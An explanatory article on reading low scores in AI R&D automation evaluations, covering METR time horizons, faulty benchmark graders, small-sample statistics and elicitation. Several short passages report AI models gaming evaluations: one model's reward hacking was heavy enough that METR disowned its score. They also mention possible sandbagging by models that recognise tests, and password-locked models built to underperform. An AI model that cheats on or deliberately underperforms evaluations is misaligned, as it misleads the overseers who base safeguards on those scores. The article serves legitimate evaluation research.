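# Interpreting low scores on AI R&amp;D automation evaluations

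## What these evaluations measure and why a low score is ambiguous

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the engineering and research that go into making and improving AI systems, without human help. An AI R&D automation evaluation tests how much of that work a system can already do. AI companies run these evaluations on their new models, and outside organisations run others. People use the results to help decide on safeguards and forecast how fast AI will improve.

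Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into four stages: finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging the code), running them, and analysing the results. They use "automation" more loosely than the definition above, for any degree of AI involvement in these stages. They also point out that most existing tests cover software engineering, and few test whether a system can pick a good idea. One reason is that a program can check whether code runs faster, but nobody has written one that reliably checks whether a research direction was worth taking.

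In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI and showed them engineering evaluations then under development. Six predicted that a system able to solve them could automate a significant part of AI R&D. The other two objected that real research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but the objection still applies to any suite of mostly well-specified coding problems.

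### Four kinds of evidence

Most published scores come from suites of fixed engineering tasks. Each task comes with instructions and starting files, and a program marks the result. The best-known suite belongs to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes its first version, which had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are tasks that take a person less than a minute, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and around 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that give a human expert eight hours each. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the internal vectors that stand for words) have been scrambled (AXRP podcast,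 *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*).

These evaluations test an agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The score measures the combined performance of the model and scaffold.

Evaluations of whole research projects are much more open-ended, because the agent gets a goal and has to find the ideas as well as carry them out. METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to this. The speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 its volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models continue from an already heavily optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5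 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively.

The raw score of 1.5%, which looks low, is close to meaningless without an estimate of what such gains cost in human labour. The volunteers had made 82 separate improvements over the life of the contest, and METR estimates that each further 1% had cost them about $2,500 of skilled labour, though it calls this figure very uncertain.

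A third kind of evidence is how often agents succeed at real work inside laboratories, rather than at tasks designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Laboratories also survey their staff to try to measure uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI help than without it. In informal polls at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, treated those answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)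 reports METR's two reasons, which were that people put little effort into their answers and that speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. This is an estimate of acceleration, the speed at which capabilities improve compared with an earlier reference period, which can stay modest while uplift is large.

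There is a separate reason to discount self-reports. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) estimates that the same developers were probably faster with later tools, but warns again that developers' reports of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Surveys therefore tend to overstate the speed-up, while test scores can be too high or too low, and it is harder to tell when they are too low.

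### How a time horizon is computed

METR usually reports its results as a time horizon rather than a percentage of tasks solved. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure. RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours by definition, and METR relies on estimates for some others.

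Next, the agents attempt every task several times, and METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but some produce a continuous score, so METR sets a threshold at human performance. A run that falls just short of the threshold counts the same as a run that achieved nothing. Kwa and colleagues note that this mattered most on hard tasks such as RE-Bench, where the models of early 2025 made partial progress but mostly scored zero.

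Finally METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human. The values of *h* and *β* come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

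This example uses an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, because the suite cannot reliably measure the newest ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 was well below that limit, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, according to the January release notes for the suite's second version (METR, 2026). Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The result below is calculated from those two published figures, and METR did not measure it directly.

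A success rate of 80% corresponds to odds of four to one, so at 27 minutes the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, about 1.386. Dividing this by ln(289/27), about 2.371, gives a slope *β* of about 0.585. For an eight-hour task, *t* = 480 minutes, and the expression is 0.585 × ln(289/480), about −0.297. Applying σ gives a predicted success rate of about 43%.

Claude Opus 4.5 should therefore have completed about 43% of eight-hour tasks. The table shows the same calculation for other task lengths and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and around 15 minutes at 80%.

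| Human time for the task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implied success | Claude Opus 4.5, implied success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 and the older model have similar success rates on 15-minute tasks, but Opus 4.5 is four times as successful on eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length roughly halves the older model's odds of success but reduces Opus 4.5's odds by only a third.

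An evaluator who used only eight-hour tasks would have seen the model fail more often than it succeeded, and might have called the result poor. Yet the same set of runs gave the model the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded at the time. An evaluator who cared about reliability and looked only at the 80% horizon from those runs would have seen no progress over older models. Before asking why a score is low, it helps to ask which tasks and which success rate produced it.

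The 43% is an average over eight-hour tasks, and the model's chance of success may vary widely from one task to another. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a middling average can thus be entirely dependable on some long tasks. If those are the tasks that matter for building AI systems, the average understates the model's ability to do that work.

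A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents usually finish far sooner than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the agent can do everything a professional does in two hours. The people METR timed came to each task without context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time, and the average score was 3.2. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, and they found that agents do worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict.

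### Why a failure proves less than a success

Evaluators want to know a model's capability, meaning what it can do under the best setup that the people concerned could reasonably arrange, whether or not it does so by default. A score records what the model did under one setup. If the model solves a task within the rules and without having seen the answer in training, it has shown that it can do the task. If it fails, there are at least six possible explanations.

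- The test may be faulty. In the release notes for its second suite, METR reports that it removed 15 of the original tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game, or the scoring function had errors.
- The elicitation may be weak. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, by prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training, and the score that a model loses for want of it is the elicitation gap. When METR moved its tests from one software platform to another, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks went from 94 minutes to 78. The uncertainty ranges around those two figures overlap widely, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly worse on the new platform.
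- The model may refuse the task, or not try very hard. Kwa and colleagues read through 32 failed runs by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and classed 16 of them as premature abandonment: the agent gave up midway, or handed in an answer without checking it. They could not tell whether harder tasks or a quirk of o1 explained this.
- The model may have cheated. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and evaluators call it cheating when it breaks the task's rules. METR's standard rule counts a cheating run as a failure. Under that rule GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, R&D World reports, but METR had detected so much cheating that it did not stand behind the number.
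- The model may be sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them and behave differently as a result. They raise this about tests of misbehaviour, but a model that can tell a test from real work has what it needs to underperform selectively.
- Or the model cannot do the work.

Readers usually take a low score to mean the last of these. Evaluators call the first two spurious failures because they come from the test or its setup, not from the model's limits. The middle cases are harder to classify. A model that gives up easily by default may well persist under a different prompt, in which case the failure was one of elicitation. If no reasonable setup makes it persist, then its tendency to give up is a limit on its capabilities. When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether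 it could have completed the task legitimately.

A pass is stronger evidence of ability than a fail is of inability, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model that can do a task still fails the test 30% of the time, for any of the reasons above, and a model that cannot do it passes by luck 1% of the time. The able model is then 70 times as likely to pass as the unable one (70% against 1%), but the unable model is only 3.3 times as likely to fail as the able one (99% against 30%). If a worse test makes the able model fail 60% of the time, it is still 40 times as likely to pass as the unable one. But the unable model is now less than twice as likely to fail as the able one, so a fail is very weak evidence of inability.

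This asymmetry depends on the successes being genuine, so somebody has to check them. If the unable model can also pass 20% of the time by cheating, and nobody catches it, a pass in the first example favours ability by only 3.5 to one. Leaked test answers have the same effect, and Chan and colleagues list contaminated training data among the ways benchmarks can overstate capability. METR searches its runs for reward hacks with automated tools and by hand, and human reviewers then review whatever is flagged.

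Repeating a test averages out luck, but it does not correct for a broken scoring function or a scaffold that mangles the model's tool calls, because these affect every run. Six failures in a row on one task might mean that the model cannot do it, or that nothing could have passed. METR guards against the second possibility by having a person complete each task at least once. This shows that a solution exists, but not that the agent had a fair chance of finding it.

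### Who relies on the scores, and what mistakes cost

AI companies are the most direct users of these evaluations. Many have committed, in published safety policies, to basing a model's safeguards on its measured capabilities. A low score is evidence for an inability argument, the case that a model is safe to train or deploy because it lacks a dangerous capability. Outside reviewers then have to judge whether the company's argument is sound. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models up to and including Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to unpublished material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, which is different from saying that the risk was high.

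Governments also have an interest in the results. Chan and colleagues mention decisions about what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's time-horizon chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that time horizons keep rising.

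Underestimating a model's abilities delays safeguards. Staff may give the model work that nobody reviews closely enough, and automated researchers can produce code and experiments faster than people can check them. A regulator who relies on the same estimate will plan for a slower pace than the real one. A similar underestimate may already have occurred with acceleration. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

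Overestimating a model's capabilities is also harmful. A company that does so spends money and researchers' time on protections it does not yet need, and delays any benefits the model would have brought. Governments that believe automation is closer than it is may rush into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable, a risk Chan and colleagues associate with rapid progress generally.

A laboratory will probably notice sooner if it has overrated a model than if it has underrated one. It tends to discover overrating when it gives the model real work and the results are wrong. If it has underrated the model, it has less reason to check again because of the low score.

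## Checking the score: broken tasks, baselines and small samples

The first checks on a low score need no new experiments. The evaluator already has the grading code, the number of tasks and runs, and the transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and every response from its tools. It makes sense to start with the transcripts, because a fault found there changes the score used in every later calculation.

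### Reading the failed runs

In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. For example, the agent's code may have cut off the end of the instructions, a file may be missing, or a wrongly set time limit may have stopped the run early. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in the task. METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for the cases in between. For example, if an agent runs out of budget because it checks every step so carefully, a prompt telling it to hurry would improve its performance on this task but might worsen it on others.

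Some faults affect only the agent. A website may block the agent because it behaves like a bot, or the agent's model may respond so slowly that the program the agent is using times out.

Failures caused by bugs are always spurious, but failures caused by the model's habits are harder to classify. METR counts refusals and unchecked answers as spurious, because a little training or a better scaffold would probably remove them. It suggests asking whether an attentive non-expert could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a correctable habit, but one that errs in both directions probably can't judge difficulty. METR describes these rules as informed guesses that it had not tested.

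A full evaluation produces about a thousand runs, and certain patterns in the scores show which ones to read first. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task suggest ambiguous instructions or an intermittent crash. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest a problem with the elicitation.

METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, to patch the problem and continue from that point, or to count the run as a success. All three can inflate the score if the evaluator labels too many failures spurious. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 runs, and the evaluator labels 20 of the 70 failures spurious. If a server crash ruined those 20 runs, the model passed 30 of 80 fair runs, and the correct score is 37.5%. If the model caused those failures itself, the correct score is 30%, but dropping them still gives 37.5%, and counting them as successes gives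 50%. Rerunning them gives about 36%, because the model would pass about six of the 20 on a second attempt.

Checking only the failures for reasons to discount them biases the score, because lucky passes go unchecked. Rerunning every attempt at the affected task, including the passes, avoids this bias.

METR acknowledges that misclassified failures can make an estimate too high or too low. For safety evaluations, it worries more about scores that are too low, because a company may benefit from making a model look weak. In its guidelines, METR therefore tells evaluators not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the score, and it treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming.

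### When the grader rejects correct work

A transcript may also show that the agent completed the task but the grader marked it as failed. The best-documented examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems based on reported issues in open-source Python projects. The model is given the issue report and the code from before the fix, and its own fix must pass all of the hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

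Many faults remained after that review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

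In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three separate issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, 362 of which were not audited. But the 59.4% is more useful for interpreting failures, because it means that most of the problems o3 could not reliably solve were faulty. As models improve, they solve the fair problems, and their failures become concentrated in the broken ones. A failure on an old benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of inability for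 a strong model than for a weak one.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, so scores can't be corrected simply by treating 83.6% as the maximum. On one of these problems, the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required. Scores on this benchmark therefore include both unfair failures and passes that depended on memory, and no single correction removes both.

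OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and labelled 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, labelled 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

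A high rate of broken tasks doesn't, on its own, show that a score is too low. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

Both benchmarks test general coding, so their fault rates are not estimates for AI R&D suites. OpenAI traces many of the faults to tests that programmers originally wrote to check one specific change. Tasks designed as evaluations from the start should have fewer of these faults, though they can have their own scoring errors. An evaluator can check for scoring errors by taking the tasks the model fails most often, writing a correct solution to each that differs from the reference, and submitting it to the grader.

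### What zero and one mean

Many machine learning tasks produce a measurement, such as how long a program takes to run, and evaluators often convert this into a normalised score. Zero might be the program the agent started with, and one a reference solution written by an expert:

$$s = \frac{x - x_0}{x_1 - x_0}$$

Here *x* is the agent's result, *x*₀ the starting point and *x*₁ the reference. Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds, the expert's takes 20 and the agent's takes 60. The agent scores 0.5. An evaluator who thinks that each halving of the time is equally difficult would use logarithms, which gives the same program 0.32. If the reference were a champion's program that took 10 seconds, the agent's program would score 0.44 under the first formula.

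The choice of zero point can matter even more. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR's agents started from the contest's 78th record, and the best agent made it 1.5% faster. On a logarithmic scale with the original 45-minute run at 0 and the 78th record at 1, this agent would have started at 1 and finished at about 1.004. Someone who saw only the final score might think the agent had matched the best human work by itself.

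The human baseline can be just as uncertain. The Decoder reports that METR estimated how much work people need for a 1% speed-up by interviewing two contributors and by using an AI model's estimates. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours, and the contributors said most of that time went into ideas that failed.

Time horizons also depend on a human baseline. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it times lack context. METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. For both reasons, a model's horizon would be shorter if METR measured it against laboratory staff.

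Other choices work in the opposite direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent would increase the measured task lengths. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would increase average times by about 25%. A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports evidence that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on who provides the baseline.

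In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. This is a serious problem for any claim that a model can do what an engineer does in a given number of hours, but it matters less for comparisons between models on the same tasks. If the baseliners were all slow by a similar proportion, every model's horizon would be too long by that proportion, and the ratios between models would stay the same.

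### How pass-or-fail scoring hides partial skill

In the running-time example, an evaluator who set a pass mark at the expert's 20 seconds would give the agent no credit for cutting the time from 100 seconds to 60.

Tasks with many steps magnify this effect. If a task has twenty steps that must all go right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

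| Success rate per step | Success rate over twenty steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a 20-step task where every step must succeed, an agent that improves from 80% to 90% success per step has halved its errors, but its score rises by only eleven percentage points. A further improvement to 99% adds seventy. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes notice their mistakes, and an agent with 95% success per step would finish 60% of the time instead of 36% if it caught and fixed half of its errors. An evaluator who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the agent failed at the second step or the nineteenth.

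The jump can happen between one model and the next. In an analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on the public tasks in its suite. On a RE-Bench task that involves reinforcement learning on a small chat model, the pass rate went from 0% to 100%, a jump that Opus 4.5's score gave no indication of. On the task with scrambled embeddings, it went from 50% to 100%. Because these tasks are public, METR asked Anthropic about them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR thinks that the scores are legitimate and that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems.

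### What a run of failures can rule out

Even with a sound task and a fair grader, a handful of failures leaves a lot of room for a model to be capable. Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is *p* and it makes *n* independent attempts. The probability that it fails all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

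Any success rate above this bound would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, and two failures out of two rule out almost nothing. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. That success rate could matter a great deal to a laboratory that can run the model thousands of times and keep whatever works.

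METR launches six runs per task, which puts an upper bound of 39% on the model's success rate for any task it never solves. Pooling tasks helps less than it would if all runs were independent, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If a model failed all six runs on each of five long tasks, the table would give a bound of 10% for the 30 failures. But if runs on the same task always had the same outcome, there would be only five independent results, and the bound on the share of similar tasks the model can solve would be 45%. The true bound lies between these two, so adding a new task usually helps more than repeating an old one.

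### Why estimates become vague at the top of METR's suite

METR's second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 66 very short ones, and five from RE-Bench. Only 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

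METR calculates its 95% intervals by bootstrapping: it repeatedly draws random samples from its own results and refits the curve to each one. The samples vary in which groups of related tasks they include, which tasks within each group, and which runs. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 release, and the figures for Opus 4.6 include a small statistical correction from March. The last column is calculated from the intervals.

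| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 5 to 66 hours | about 13 |

To estimate a model's horizon, the suite needs tasks the model can do and harder ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to set an upper limit. The top of its interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task and comes entirely from extending the fitted curve. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker on an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours for the same model. Becker thought that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

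METR's March analysis shows how much the 12-hour figure depends on a few results. The figure fell to seven hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply, which shortened the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

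The bootstrap does not include errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of about four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labeled lengths, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

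These corrections mostly lower the central estimate for the strongest models, but the interval is still too wide to rule out a much longer horizon. If a company's safety policy set a limit of, say, 40 hours, an estimate of 12 hours would look comfortably below it, but the interval would extend well above it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models attempt the same tasks and many of the errors are shared.

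Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but Lee points out that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In November 2026 METR released an update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times. These should help to set an upper limit on what strong models can do, but where the human times are estimates, errors in those estimates will matter more.

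### What a score report has to state

METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to read every run that fell short of the best possible score, describe why it failed, and list any warning signs. For a reader to repeat the checks above, a report also needs to give:

- the number of tasks at each length, the number of runs per task, and the results for each task as well as the average;
- every run that the evaluators excluded, repeated or re-scored, with the reason and the total score before and after;
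- any known faults in the graders, and whether the graders accept correct solutions that differ from the reference;
- the results that count as zero and one, the pass mark, and the raw measurements behind any pass-or-fail score;
- who provided the human baseline, how many people attempted each task and failed, and which times are estimates;
- the uncertainty interval, and whether it allows for the choice of tasks or only for variation between runs.

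METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can recalculate its horizons and intervals. They cannot check most of the graders, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. Publishing the tasks would make the graders easier to inspect, but would also let them and their solutions leak into training data. In its guidelines, METR suggests having a third party read the transcripts and confirm that the evaluators classified each failure properly, which would allow an outside check without publishing the tasks.

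## Eliciting the model's best performance

After the evaluator corrects a score for broken tasks and faulty graders, some genuine failures by the agent usually remain. A better prompt, a larger budget or a different scaffold might turn some of these into passes. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, cites research in which such changes helped as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

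METR gives three reasons for testing an improved agent rather than the unmodified model. Anyone who steals the model, or works at the company that made it, can fine-tune it or build better tools for it. If the company releases the model widely, its users will try many different approaches. An outside evaluator may also worry that the company has trained the model to fail these tasks, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to raise the score. For AI R&D the first reason probably matters most, because the people who would use a model to automate research have the most access to it and a strong incentive to improve its performance.

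### The procedure

METR's guidelines and AISI's protocol lead to roughly the same sequence of steps.

1. Divide the tasks into a development set, for tuning the agent, and a held-out set, for the final score.
2. Build a basic setup and record its score as a baseline. METR's minimum is a model with basic training in following instructions and using tools, which can reason in writing before it acts, use a command line, and manage tasks too long to fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). AISI also recommends a small pilot study.
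3. Run the agent on the development set, read the failures, and classify them by how easily somebody could fix them.
4. Fix what can be fixed, starting with the most common causes, and run the development set again. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.
5. Freeze the setup and run the held-out tasks. Repair any bugs and other spurious failures that appear, but leave the real ones.
6. Describe the remaining failures, and state whether there is any known way to improve the score easily.

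For tradeoffs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others, METR lets the evaluator either correct the problem wherever it appears, including in the held-out runs, or try to train or prompt it away on the development set and then count any remaining failures as real. The evaluator should choose before seeing the held-out results, so that the choice doesn't depend on which option gives the preferred score.

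*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using two to five tasks for experimenting by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, describes tuning and scoring on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

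These percentages are a rule of thumb. The network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with very many items could use a smaller share of them for tuning. It leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other guidance. The percentages don't work well for small AI R&D suites. RE-Bench has seven tasks, so a 75/25 split would leave two for the score. In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) suggests tuning on its public tasks, scoring on its private ones, and writing more practice tasks if there are too few. Keeping related tasks on the same side of the split also makes sense, because a trick that solves one will often solve the others.

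The evaluator can test the elicitation procedure itself. METR recommends running it on a model whose abilities are well known, to see whether the score is as expected. It also suggests trying a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless a cue is present. If the elicitation is good enough, the lock should not affect the final score. A score may also be low because the company hosting the model is running a degraded version, for example one with reduced numerical precision. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores should reveal this.

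### Prompts, tools and memory

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, and they work best against recurring unhelpful behavior. For METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 noticed at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway. The researcher thought that prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might improve their performance moderately.

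Small changes can also make an agent worse. GPT-4 did noticeably worse in METR's versions of two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, than in METR's own simple scaffold (METR, 2024).

METR found no clear benefit from companies' coding scaffolds, although companies have put a lot of work into them. METR resampled its results many times, and Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's plain scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in the plain scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. One possible reason is that people usually supervise these scaffolds as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone.

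Scaffolds made a much bigger difference in Gundlach, Brown and colleagues' analysis of data from 18 models on coding, science and web browsing benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Most specialised scaffolds improved accuracy over a general-purpose one, but on GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, the switch helped some models and hurt others. Switching also changed the ranking of the models considerably on most benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues therefore recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best when the aim is to measure maximum capability. Their comparison depends heavily on the quality of the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, and they warn that the specialised scaffolds may not work as well outside the benchmarks they were designed for.

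### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent example of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The test involves no AI research. On 3 September 2026, Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

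The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the lower-scoring one, the Standard harness, as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. From one move to the next, the model keeps only what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it compacts long histories by replacing older material with a condensed version. ARC Prize ran the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

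| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the full run cost about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter harness and $26,000 in the Standard one.

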